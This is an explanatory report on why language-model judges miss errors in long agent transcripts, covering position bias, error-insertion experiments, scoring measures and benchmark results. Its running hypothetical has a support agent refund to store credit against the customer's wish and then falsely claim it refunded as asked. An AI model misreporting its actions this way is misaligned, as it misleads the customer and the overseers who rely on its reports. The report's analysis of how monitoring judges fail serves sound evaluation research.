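# How Long Transcripts Limit Language-Model Judges

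## What does a language-model judge read, and why does length matter?

A language-model judge is a language model that grades the output of another model. It reads a transcript, the written record of a conversation or of an AI agent's run, and returns a score, a verdict, a preference between two transcripts or a label for each step. Developers turned to judges because human grading is slow. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), data-science professionals took about 20 minutes to review each customer-support transcript, even though they only had to rule on steps that a judge had already flagged.

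The practice took its present form in 2023, when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues compared language-model judges with human raters in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The benchmark they wrote consisted of two-turn conversations. Agents now produce records of 50 or 100 steps, and good agreement on two turns doesn't guarantee good agreement on records that long.

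### The transcript and the verdict

Suppose a support agent handles a refund in a 60-step conversation, where a step is one agent message or action and the response it receives. Each step is 1,500 tokens, the units in which models process text, so the transcript is 90,000 tokens long. At step 4, the customer says that the refund must go to her original card. At step 31, the agent refunds her to store credit instead, and the refund tool returns a success message. At step 60, the agent tells her that it has issued the refund as she asked.

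The transcript of such a run contains the customer's messages, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results, and often the agent's instructions and private reasoning. Tool output tends to make up most of the text. In *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of 1,170 runs in which agents develop research proposals, tool output makes up 76.5% of the characters, the agent's reasoning 21.4% and its visible messages 0.1%. Messages make up a larger share of a support conversation, but the imbalance is common. *TrajLong* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agent's reasoning, calls and replies accounted for 22.5% of the tokens in coding runs and 9.8% in search runs.

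The judge receives the transcript, instructions, usually some criteria, and sometimes a reference answer. On ten mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials with a plain prompt, but in only 3 of 20 with a reference solution. In single-pass judging, the judge gets the whole transcript in one call. In per-step judging, it gives one verdict at a time. Pisupati and colleagues showed their judges each step and everything before it, but nothing after it, and asked for a written critique followed by a yes or no on whether the step contained an error.

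A judge's output depends on the judging format. A scoring judge gives the refund conversation a number, such as 3 out of 10, and a pass/fail judge should return a fail. A preference judge compares the transcript with a second one of the same task, which doubles the reading to 180,000 tokens if the two are equally long. Step labels give the most detail. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) labels each agent step +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Under its rule for propagating errors, later steps that depend on a mistake also get −1 until the agent corrects it. Step 31 would therefore get −1, and so would step 60, which depends on it. Identifying step 31 as the point where the agent went wrong is called localisation, and it is harder for a judge than returning only a fail.

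Sometimes ordinary software can do the grading. τ-bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark that Pisupati and colleagues used, compares the final state of the shop's database with a known correct state, which would reveal a refund sent to the wrong place. A company that grades real conversations rarely has a correct final state to compare against, so it uses a judge.

### From verdict to reward

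Verdicts feed into training by two main routes. Developers can filter, keeping the transcripts that a judge passes and fine-tuning the agent to imitate them. Or they can use the verdict as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the agent attempts a task several times and the training algorithm makes the actions in better-rewarded attempts more likely. In its simplest form the change to the model's parameters θ is

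Δθ ∝ (r − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here r is the reward for the attempt, b is the average reward of the agent's other attempts at the same task, and π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the agent takes action aₜ after history hₜ. The factor (r − b) is the same for every step. Suppose the other attempts average 0.5. If the judge passes the refund transcript (r = 1), all 60 actions get a weight of +0.5, including the refund to store credit. If the judge catches the error (r = 0), they all get −0.5, so missing the error makes training reinforce the mistaken refund instead of discouraging it.

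For this reason, Fan and colleagues describe rewards for whole runs as coarse and sparse. They argue for step-level verdicts, which can penalise step 31 without penalising the sound steps. They also point out that mistakes with tools are often irreversible, since an agent cannot, for example, unsend an email. But step-level verdicts only help if they are right, and the models Fan and colleagues tested as judges leaned towards positive verdicts.

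### A transcript that does not fit, and one that fits but reads badly

A token is a word or part of one, and averages about three-quarters of an English word according to teaching material from the University of New Mexico, so 90,000 tokens would be about 67,500 words of prose. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts everything in the request towards it, including tool results and tool definitions, as well as the model's output and reasoning. A judge's instructions and reasoning therefore share the window with the transcript. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's current model, has a window of 1 million tokens.

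Some transcripts exceed even that. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested how well eight models could find the errors in 148 raw logs of agent runs. Logs from GAIA, a set of research questions, averaged 287,000 tokens, and the longest reached 7.5 million. Logs from SWE-bench, where agents repair software, averaged 617,000. Three of the eight models could not take the SWE-bench logs as input. Input that is too long has to be cut, and *SHIELDA* (2025), a catalogue of failures in agent workflows, lists cases in which early content, including instructions and safety checks, disappears without notice. A cut like that would remove step 4 from the refund conversation. The remaining text would contain no visible error, so a judge that passed it would be correctly grading the text it received.

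The refund transcript fits in a modern million-token window, filling 9% of it. The other difficulty is that a model may take in every token and still make poor use of some of them. Anthropic's *Context windows* warns developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows. A developer can predict an overflow by counting tokens beforehand, but poor reading produces no error message and the verdict looks like any other, so detecting it requires a test with known errors.

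### How long transcripts are

Transcript length varies widely with the task. Besides the collections above, *ReCast* (2026) provides runs for tracing failures to particular steps, *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) studies coding runs of up to 100 steps, and *AgentHorizon* (2026) tests judges on long tasks in desktop applications.

| Source | Kind of run | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
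| Peng and colleagues | Customer service (NVIDIA training data) | – | about 4,400 (mean) |
| Fan and colleagues | Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 12.6 in successful runs, 15.8 in failed ones (mean) | – |
| *ReCast* | Runs for failure tracing | 17.2 successful, 25.9 failed (mean) | 5,600 successful, 8,300 failed (mean) |
| *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* | Coding | up to 100 | 36,000 (median) |
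| Peng and colleagues | Search, real user tasks | 16.4 tool calls (mean) | 65,900 (mean) |
| Peng and colleagues | Coding, real user tasks | 51.9 tool calls (mean) | 82,600 (mean) |
| *IdeaTrail* | Research proposals | 134 messages (median) | 110,800 (median) |
| *AgentHorizon* | Desktop applications | 121 (median), 358 (maximum) | screenshots |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Raw logs, GAIA and SWE-bench | – | 287,000 and 617,000 (means) |

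By these figures, a support conversation of 90,000 tokens is unusually long. It has about as many tokens per tool call as a typical coding run, which has about 1,600 in Peng and colleagues' data.

The format in which a run is stored also affects its length. The median run in *IdeaTrail* takes 73,300 tokens as message text alone and 110,800 as a complete record, because field names, tool definitions and punctuation add about 50%. For computer-use runs, *AgentHorizon* shrank every screenshot to 512 by 332 pixels to keep the input manageable, and for some judges it combined four screenshots into one image.

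Failed runs are often longer than successful ones because failing agents tend to keep trying. In *ReCast*, failed runs took about 50% more steps, and Fan and colleagues saw the same tendency in three of their four task sets. The longest transcripts a judge reads therefore come disproportionately from failed runs, where there is a problem to find.

### What researchers had learned about long inputs by 2025

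The best-known finding predates most work on agent transcripts. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, high when the passage came first or last and low when it came in between. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy dropped by more than 20 percentage points at some positions, and at worst fell below the 56.1% it scored without any passages. Versions of the same model with larger context windows did no better on inputs that fit in both.

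A model can encode where an item is in its input and still fail to use it. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, repeated the task on small open models and trained a simple classifier on each layer's internal activations to predict where the needed item was. With 100 key-value pairs, the prediction was always nearly perfect from at least one layer, even when the model answered wrongly. Items in the middle took more layers to locate, and answers were less accurate when the location emerged in later layers. Gao and colleagues concede, though, that encoding a passage's position is a weaker ability than reasoning from the passage.

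Later tests did not always find a U-shape. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally favoured text near the end of the input, and that on long inputs they often recalled the middle better than the beginning. *Context Rot* (July 2025), a report by the retrieval-software company Chroma, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, varying the input length while keeping the task equally difficult. Every model got worse as the input grew, but moving a planted sentence among 11 positions made no notable difference. In the most realistic test, models answered questions about a chat history, and all did markedly better when given only the roughly 300 relevant tokens than when given the full history of about 113,000. Extended reasoning raised both scores but did not close the gap. Distractors, sentences that resemble the right one but don't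 answer the question, lowered performance further, especially in longer inputs.

Chroma has a commercial interest in short, well-selected inputs, and several generations of models have appeared since. Still, the finding that performance drops as inputs get longer is more robust than the finding about position. The part of the input a model handles worst seems to depend on the model, the task and the input's length.

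Researchers have proposed several compatible causes. Some come from the architecture of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the first tokens feed into everything that follows, while the last token has a direct route to the output. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives a U-shape in untrained models from these two facts alone. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) adds the way models encode position, and its predictions came close to the measured influence of input tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) likewise traces the bias to how the one-way reading order and the position encoding interact.

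Those accounts explain why position matters. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) offers softmax crowding as a better candidate for why length itself matters. A transformer divides its attention among all tokens in shares that sum to one. If one relevant token has a score of s and the other n − 1 tokens have a score of 0, the relevant token receives a share of eˢ / (eˢ + n − 1). To receive half of the attention, it needs a score of ln(n − 1), which is 5.7 for 300 tokens and 11.4 for 90,000. The paper also cites training that rarely covers distant positions as a cause.

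Training plays some part in how well a model uses the middle of a long text. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that largely overcame its weakness there after fine-tuning on questions whose answers depended on short segments of a long text. But Liu and colleagues found the U-shape in a model both before and after instruction tuning, so instruction tuning did not create it.

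### Why the refund error is easy to miss

The customer gives her instruction only once, at step 4, in perhaps 20 tokens, or one part in 4,500 of the transcript. It comes early, which would be an advantage according to the 2023 results but not according to the *HELMET* results. The surrounding steps probably also mention cards, credits and amounts, and these mentions are distractors in Chroma's sense.

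The models in all those experiments also had an advantage that the judge lacks, because their question named what to look for. A judge asked whether the agent made any mistake has to work out for itself that a remark about a card is worth remembering. And because a transformer reads in one direction, its representation of step 4 can't reflect what happens at step 31. It can connect the two only at step 31 or later, across about 40,000 tokens.

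Step 31 is in the exact middle of the transcript. A judge that saw only this step would have good reason to label it +1, because agents routinely issue refunds to store credit and the tool's success message shows only that the call went through, not that the refund was what the customer wanted. Step 31 is a long-range dependency violation, a step that looks correct alone but conflicts with something established many steps earlier.

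At step 60, the agent then falsely claims that the refund went out as the customer asked, which is what the judge has to check. The claim is fluent, relevant and in the last position, where most of these studies found that models read well. A judge with a recency bias, which gives late messages more weight than their content warrants, would believe the claim. To fail the transcript, the judge must weigh a plain statement in the last 1,500 tokens against a tool call 29 steps earlier and a customer's request 27 steps before that.

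## How do experiments isolate the effect of transcript length?

To test whether length makes judges miss errors like the one at step 31, experimenters use error insertion, in which they place known errors in correct transcripts and control the length themselves. Comparing a judge's accuracy on short and long real transcripts would not isolate the effect of length, because those transcripts also differ in other ways.

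### Why natural transcripts mislead

Coding agents' failed runs tend to be longer than their successful ones, by 12.6% to 82.5% in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025). This is partly because hard tasks make all agents take more steps and also make more of them fail. In *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), failed runs were longer for every agent overall, but among runs on the same task, the successful ones were 10% longer. If a judge does worse on long transcripts, the reason may be the difficulty of the tasks rather than the length of the transcripts.

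Long transcripts are also more likely to contain errors. If an agent errs at 1% of its steps, a 10-step run has a 10% chance of at least one error, and a 60-step run has a 45% chance. A transcript with several errors is also easier to flag than a transcript with one. A judge with a 50% chance of noticing any given error will flag half of the transcripts with one error, but 88% of those with three. Recall could therefore rise with length even if the judge reads long transcripts less well.

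Localisation scores, by contrast, fall as transcripts get longer even if the judge reads each step equally well. A random guess finds the faulty step one time in six in a 6-step transcript, but only one time in sixty in a 60-step transcript. Scores that require every step label to be right fall even faster. A judge that labels 97% of steps correctly gets every label right in 60% of 17-step transcripts, but in only 16% of 60-step ones.

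Length can mean the number of steps or the number of tokens. Ten steps with huge tool outputs can fill as many tokens as 60 ordinary steps. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) separated steps from tokens for agents carrying out tasks, using natural, compressed and padded histories. Success declined as the number of dependent steps grew, and padding did not make the decline significantly steeper. The result may not apply to judges, which only read the steps, but experiments on judges need the same separation.

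### How error insertion works

The full design has five stages, shown here with the refund conversation.

1. **Take a correct run.** In this version, the agent refunds the customer's original card. The experimenter has to verify the run, because an unnoticed error would make a justified flag look like a false alarm. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, accepted runs by medical-records agents only if they passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker.
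2. **Insert one error of a fixed type at a known step.** The experimenter changes the refund to store credit and, where possible, executes the changed call again so that the tool's response is genuine.
3. **Keep the original as the clean twin.** The two transcripts differ only at the refund step. The closing message is the same in both, true in the clean twin and false in the faulty transcript.
4. **Add the same filler to both twins.** A 10-step version might contain only the request, the refund, the closing message and the steps that connect them. Exchanges about the customer's other orders could extend it to 30 and then 60 steps, or from 15,000 to 45,000 and 90,000 tokens.
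5. **Vary the position of the error while holding the length constant.** The refund could come early, in the middle or late.

The last stage is more complicated for a long-range dependency violation, because it matters both where the customer states her wish and where the agent ignores it. Filler before step 4 moves both points later but still leaves 27 steps between them, while filler between them increases that distance. If an experiment doesn't control the distance, its results can't show whether an effect comes from position or from distance.

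As another control, Ghafouri added 60 runs with harmless edits, such as reordered fields or a trailing zero on a number. If a judge flags these runs, it is reacting to the editing itself.

Some experiments cover only part of this design. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) varied both response length and error position, but in single written answers rather than agent runs. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) shortened the input instead of padding it, giving models either a full scientific paper or only the page with the error. That comparison had to leave out errors spanning several sections. It would not work for the refund example either, because the error in step 31 is visible only to a judge that also sees step 4.

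### How to score the judge

Suppose a judge reads 100 faulty transcripts and their 100 clean twins, and flags 70 of the faulty ones and 30 of the clean ones. Its recall is 70% and its false-alarm rate is 30%. Its discrimination, recall minus false-alarm rate, is 40 percentage points, or 0.40. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses discrimination as its main measure because a useless reviewer that flags everything has perfect recall but zero discrimination.

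With twins, the same number can be calculated from pairs:

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

Here b₁₀ is the number of pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty transcript, b₀₁ is the number in which it flags only the clean one, and n is the total number of pairs. If the judge flags only the faulty transcript in 45 pairs, only the clean one in 5, both in 25 and neither in 25, then Δ is again (45 − 5) / 100 = 0.40.

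The clean twins matter especially when length varies. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, found that judges caught more errors when they reviewed more planned actions at once, but also rejected more correct plans.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is useful when a judge gives scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty transcript gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three faulty transcripts score 90, 60 and 40, and three clean ones score 50, 40 and 10. The faulty transcript scores higher in seven of the nine pairings and ties in one, so the AUROC is 7.5 / 9, or 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. If extra length adds 20 points to every score, more clean transcripts will cross a fixed threshold, but the AUROC will stay the same. A falling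 AUROC means the judge has become worse at telling the two groups apart.

First-error accuracy measures localisation as the share of faulty transcripts for which the judge names the exact step of the first error. Some papers calculate this share over all faulty transcripts, and others over only those the judge flagged. If the judge flags 70 of 100 faulty transcripts and names the right step in 35, its first-error accuracy is 35% by the first method and 50% by the second.

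### Locating inserted mistakes in dialogues

*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) created mistakes by corrupting the agent's instructions. It replaced 30% of the workflow rules with incompatible variants, and in half of the dialogues it also replaced a conditional rule. A simulated customer then steered the conversation towards the altered rules. Because the software selected the rule for each turn, it could label the turns automatically. The 318 dialogues averaged 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations.

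Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the best general-purpose model at finding violations, flagging 91% to 95% of the violating turns, depending on the domain. But it got the rule and the verdict right at every turn in only 49% to 57% of conversations. Much of this gap arises because one wrong label among 17 makes the whole conversation count as wrong. Yang and colleagues examined 256 violations that GPT-5 had missed and found that it had matched the turn to the wrong rule in 180 of them.

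Scores for locating errors also need to be compared with guessing. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) inserted misreadings of customers' requirements into task-oriented dialogues, for example changing "east" to "west". Picking a candidate error at random found a misreading 52.8% of the time, and always picking the first candidate found one 53.0% of the time. The paper's own method, a probabilistic calculation rather than a language-model judge, reached 75.8%. Guessing did well because these dialogues had few candidates and sometimes several misreadings. A score of 50% would be slightly worse than guessing there, but 30 times better than chance in a 60-step transcript with one error.

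### A test on refund requests

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) applied the twin design to a simulated refund desk. A scripted agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, issues a refund or escalates the case, and replies. The script is correct by construction, so the clean runs need no human labels. To make a faulty run, a program changes one step and replays the calls in a fresh copy of the simulated shop. The 400 runs include 100 clean ones and 50 for each of six fault types.

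The two main judges used the same model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. The reply-only judge saw the request and the final reply. The step-checking judge saw the whole run and was told to check each step.

| Inserted fault | Does the reply change? | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: discrimination | Step-checking judge: recall | Step-checking judge: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
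| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stops before resolving the case | Yes | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

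For the first four fault types, the reply-only judge received the same text for the faulty run and its clean twin. It gave both the same verdict, so its recall of 34% to 76% was its flag rate on the corresponding clean runs. That rate depended on the kind of request. The judge flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent rightly escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer request. Faults that occur only in refunds therefore had higher recall. A developer who looked only at recall would conclude that the judge detects skipped eligibility checks better than wrong tool calls, when it cannot detect either. The judge would also have zero discrimination on the error at step 31, because the message at step 60 is the same in both twins.

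The step-checking judge flagged all 200 faults of those four types and none of the 100 clean runs. It named the correct step for every fault it detected except early stops, where the fault is a missing action. It caught only 9 of 50 invented promises, and 8 of those 9 contained the same sentence about a voucher.

A judge that locates faults well may still fail to recognise a correct run. Given the step-checking prompt, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters named the right step for 222 of the 297 faults it flagged, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs overall, for a recall of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 100%. A length experiment should also keep the prompt and the software fixed, because changing either can affect the results. When Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test on a newer version of the software that ran the model, recall on the first four fault types fell to between 20% and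 26%, while discrimination remained zero. When the judge could see every step but the prompt asked only about the reply, discrimination on those faults was 0.69 instead of 1.00.

Mohammadi's runs are too short and too similar in length to show how length affects judging. They have at most six steps, and the step-checking prompts average about 1,000 tokens, including instructions. The refund transcript in this report's example is about 90 times as long. The perfect scores show that a modest model can check a refund procedure when the record fits on a page or two. Those scores would make a good baseline for a test that adds filler to the same runs.

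Ghafouri's follow-up used six judges and 416 faulty medical-records runs, with agents limited to eight rounds per task. Judges that saw only the final answer had a discrimination of −0.01 on errors that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. When judges could see the tool calls and their responses, discrimination on those errors rose to 0.81, and they flagged 7% of the correct runs. The contrast between the two views held in another domain, but again only on short runs.

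### Testing whether judges prefer longer transcripts

A preference judge needs a different test, because the two transcripts it compares may differ in length. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) starts with a correct trajectory, damages a copy, shows the judge the pair in both orders and asks which is better. Six of the nine kinds of damage affect tool calls or results: a corrupted argument, a swapped tool name, an invented call, a missing required argument, a meaningless extra argument and a corrupted result. The other three remove an intermediate step, cut the run off at its midpoint or append repeated steps.

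Padding and early termination work well together because a judge that always prefers the longer transcript would get a perfect score on a test with early termination alone, but would be wrong on every padded pair. KC defines trajectory-length bias as the share of padded pairs in which the judge prefers the padded version.

KC reports no results for trajectories. In the text version of the benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model preferred the padded answer in 7.5% of English comparisons and 25% of Hindi ones. The padding is the defect in these tests, so only the worse item has it. Measuring how length affects error detection requires the same padding in both items.

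### How many transcripts a test needs

For a measured rate p and n independent transcripts, the usual 95% margin of error is about

±1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 100 transcripts for each combination of length and position, a measured recall of 50% has a margin of error of 9.8 points, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 384 transcripts per combination. The 36 errors in the comparison of full papers with single pages would give a margin of 16 points at the same recall.

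Comparing two lengths is harder, because both measurements are uncertain. With 100 different transcripts at each length and recall near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points. Testing the judge on the same errors at both lengths usually narrows that margin. Suppose that, out of 100 errors, the judge catches 20 only in the short version and 5 only in the long one. Recall falls by 15 points, with a margin of about 9, so the drop is distinguishable from chance.

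Three lengths and three error positions make nine cells, or 900 faulty transcripts at 100 per cell. If the experimenter makes three faulty transcripts from each run, one for each error position, the same clean twin can serve all three, which adds 300 clean transcripts. With lengths of 15,000, 45,000 and 90,000 tokens, a judge would read 60 million tokens in total.

Measuring a low false-alarm rate requires many clean runs. Mohammadi's result of 0 false alarms in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty and the false-alarm rate were 3.6%, only 55% of the judge's flags would be correct. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) used 720 mathematics solutions, each in one clean and four damaged versions, which gives a margin of error of 3.7 points per version. Variants of the same run aren't independent, so a hundred variants made from 10 runs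 provide less information than one variant from each of 100 runs. Ghafouri therefore calculated uncertainty by resampling whole tasks.

### How inserted errors and filler differ from natural ones

Inserted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. Mohammadi also had the 14-billion-parameter model handle 60 refund requests itself. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 runs, all of them early stops. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 inserted early stops. The runs it missed ended with replies that sounded like a resolution. The insertion program never produced replies like these. The gap is large, though there were only 13 runs and the same model acted as agent and judge.

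Inserted errors can also be harder to diagnose than real ones. *DataTrace* (2026) tested how well three models traced faults in data pipelines to their causes. GPT-5 identified the cause of 43% of inserted faults and 70% of real ones. The three models ranked in the same order on both sets, but the sets shared no fault categories, and there were only 10 real incidents. Inserted errors seem better suited to comparing judges or lengths than to predicting recall on real transcripts.

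Low recall also partly reflects filtering when a test set excludes easy errors. Yang and colleagues kept a violation only if a judge had failed to detect it. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors inserted into scientific papers, retained 39% of the errors written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7% of those written by GPT-5 after removing invalid and easy ones.

Inserting a fault can also leave clues. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the reply still stated the authorised amount although the agent had refunded a different one, so a judge that read the steps had a second contradiction to find. When the model acted as the agent, all 20 of its refund replies stated the amount it had refunded. *CatchBench* (2026) proposes testing whether a simple detector can recognise the insertion method, and both of its fault types failed this check on one of its datasets. An experimenter could let the agent continue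 naturally after the error, but then the twins would differ in more than one step. One consequence, which *SSCBench* (2026) tracks, is that evidence against a fault may appear before or after the agent first relies on it.

Repeated steps are easy to generate as filler, but a judge may treat repetition as a fault. Mohammadi's step-checking judge flagged four of the model-driven runs that the rule-based checker had passed, and each contained a repeated call. Exchanges about the customer's other orders would be more natural, but they would mention other cards and refunds, so a drop in recall could come from distraction as well as length. Running the test with both related and unrelated filler would help separate the effects of distraction and length.

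The question the judge is asked also matters, because the right answer to some questions can change with length. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) asked models to rate the similarity of two documents that differed in one sentence, surrounded by either the original text or random text. Average similarity scores rose with document length for every model and both kinds of filler. This is partly reasonable, since one changed sentence is a smaller share of a longer document. A score out of 10 for the refund conversation might also rise if the agent handled 50 other steps well, but a pass/fail verdict on whether the agent followed the customer's refund instruction should be the same at every length.

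## Do judges miss more errors in longer transcripts, and does position matter?

Nearly every study that compared short and long agent runs found that judges locate errors less accurately in the long ones. But most of these studies used natural transcripts, and longer ones also tend to be harder, contain more errors and offer more steps to choose from. There is much less evidence that length itself makes a judge pass a faulty transcript, and even less about the effect of an error's position.

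### Step labels on short runs

The most detailed results come from Fan and colleagues' benchmark, AgentProcessBench, which has 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 human step labels. Five agent models each attempted 200 tasks, 50 from each of four sources: HotpotQA (questions that require several Wikipedia passages), GAIA (research questions), BFCL (tool use over several turns) and τ²-Bench (customer service). Two experts labelled every trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. They could consult labels from three models, which might have influenced them, so a separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without seeing the model labels. The new labels matched the originals on 84.1% of steps.

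Twenty judges then read each trajectory in a single pass, discussed the agent's steps one by one and labelled each +1, 0 or −1. Step accuracy is the share of these labels that match the human labels. First-error accuracy here covers all trajectories, including correct ones. A judge scores a point if its first −1 falls on the same step as the first −1 in the human labels, or if neither set contains a −1.

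Eight of the models came in two variants, one of which reasons at length before it answers. The prompt asked every judge for a written analysis, so even the non-reasoning variants did some reasoning in their answers.

| Judge | Step accuracy: without reasoning | Step accuracy: with reasoning | First-error accuracy: without reasoning | First-error accuracy: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.3% | 81.6% | 55.0% | 65.8% |
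| Kimi K2.5 | 71.4% | 75.9% | 56.8% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4% | 72.8% | 55.2% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.1% | 71.0% | 58.3% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 30B (2507) | 65.0% | 68.5% | 43.9% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.1% | 63.2% | 40.7% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 58.9% | 60.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.9% | 58.8% | 38.9% | 44.1% |

Reasoning raised step accuracy in all eight pairs, by 0.9 to 6.1 percentage points, and first-error accuracy in six of them, by 4.4 to 10.8 points. The exception was GPT-5.2, whose chat-tuned version beat both variants in the table, with 74.8% step accuracy and 61.1% first-error accuracy.

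To study length, Fan and colleagues scored the judges on the longest quarter of the trajectories from each source. Every judge did worse on these, with step accuracy falling by 3.8 to 13.5 points and first-error accuracy by 10.8 to 21.7. Leading models generally lost less accuracy than small open ones. Gemini 3 Flash declined substantially without reasoning but stayed relatively stable with it. If the ranges cover all the judges, however, it lost at least 10.8 points of first-error accuracy even with reasoning.

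These "long" runs have few steps. Successful HotpotQA runs average 2.7 steps, and failed τ²-Bench runs, the longest group, average 15.8. Of the 250 HotpotQA runs, 83 have four or more steps and only 18 have eight or more, so the longest quarter begins between four and seven steps. In τ²-Bench, the longest quarter begins at 15 steps or fewer, which is at most a quarter the length of the 60-step refund conversation.

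A change in the mix of runs could explain part of the drop. Failed runs make up 67% of the GAIA set but 88% of the GAIA runs with eight or more steps, and the judges tend to label steps +1. A judge that labelled every step +1 without reading anything would be right about 81% of the steps in successful GAIA runs and 27% of those in failed ones, so its step accuracy would probably fall on the longest runs too. BFCL would be a useful check, because its longest runs succeed more often than its shorter ones, but Fan and colleagues do not report the drop for each source.

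### Raw logs of hundreds of thousands of tokens

The logs in TRAIL, a benchmark from Deshpande and colleagues, are much longer. Each log divides a run into spans, which are units of activity such as one model call or one tool call. Annotators marked 841 errors in the 148 logs, an average of 5.7 per log. A judge has to name the span and category of each error.

In the benchmark's May 2025 results, all measures fell as input length rose. The correlation with length was −0.38 for location accuracy, which scores only the spans, and −0.29 for joint accuracy, which requires both the right span and the right category. In a linear fit, length accounted for about 14% of the variation in location accuracy, so most of the variation came from other sources.

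In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), Madvil, Dym and colleagues at Deepchecks, an evaluation software company, repeated the single-pass test with newer models. The table compares the GAIA logs with the SWE-bench logs, which are about twice as long on average. Category F1 combines precision and recall for the kinds of error a judge names, regardless of where it places them.

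| Judge | Tested by | Location accuracy: GAIA | Location accuracy: SWE-bench | Category F1: GAIA | Category F1: SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Deshpande and colleagues | 54.6% | 23.8% | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Deshpande and colleagues | 37.2% | 6.0% | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 | Deshpande and colleagues | 10.7% | 0.0% | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 | Madvil and colleagues | 29.2% | 7.0% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
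| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Madvil and colleagues | 33.6% | 0.0% | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Madvil and colleagues | 25.9% | 7.2% | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Location accuracy fell sharply for all six models. The 2026 scores also leave out logs that overflowed the context window (6% to 8.5% of the GAIA logs and 23% to 29% of the SWE-bench logs), so the drop appears even without the longest logs. But the three newer models were better at naming the types of error in the longer set, which would be surprising if they were simply reading the longer logs badly.

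The two sets differ in more than length. The GAIA logs come from a team of research agents running on OpenAI's o3-mini, and the SWE-bench logs come from a single coding agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Deshpande and colleagues also gave the coding agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, to provoke errors. Judges may find it easy to name violations of a few known constraints but hard to locate the spans where they occur.

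Some of the drop in location accuracy on SWE-bench may also come from judges miscopying codes from a very long log. A judge has to identify each span by a 16-character code, and a miscopied code counts as a wrong location. Madvil and colleagues define location accuracy as the share of the spans a judge names that contain an annotated error. Across both sets, 575 of the 1,987 spans contain at least one, so a judge that picked spans at random would score about 29%. Poor reading alone would not produce scores between 0% and 7%.

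Madvil and colleagues also found that the human labels were inconsistent. For the same kind of malformed tool call, annotators sometimes marked the model's span and sometimes the tool's, so a judge can find the error and still get no credit.

### Failed runs with many errors

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) sets a narrower task. The judge is told that the run failed and must name the critical step, the earliest one whose correction could have turned the failure into a success. In the refund conversation, that is step 31. Correcting the message at step 60 would make it truthful but would not move the money.

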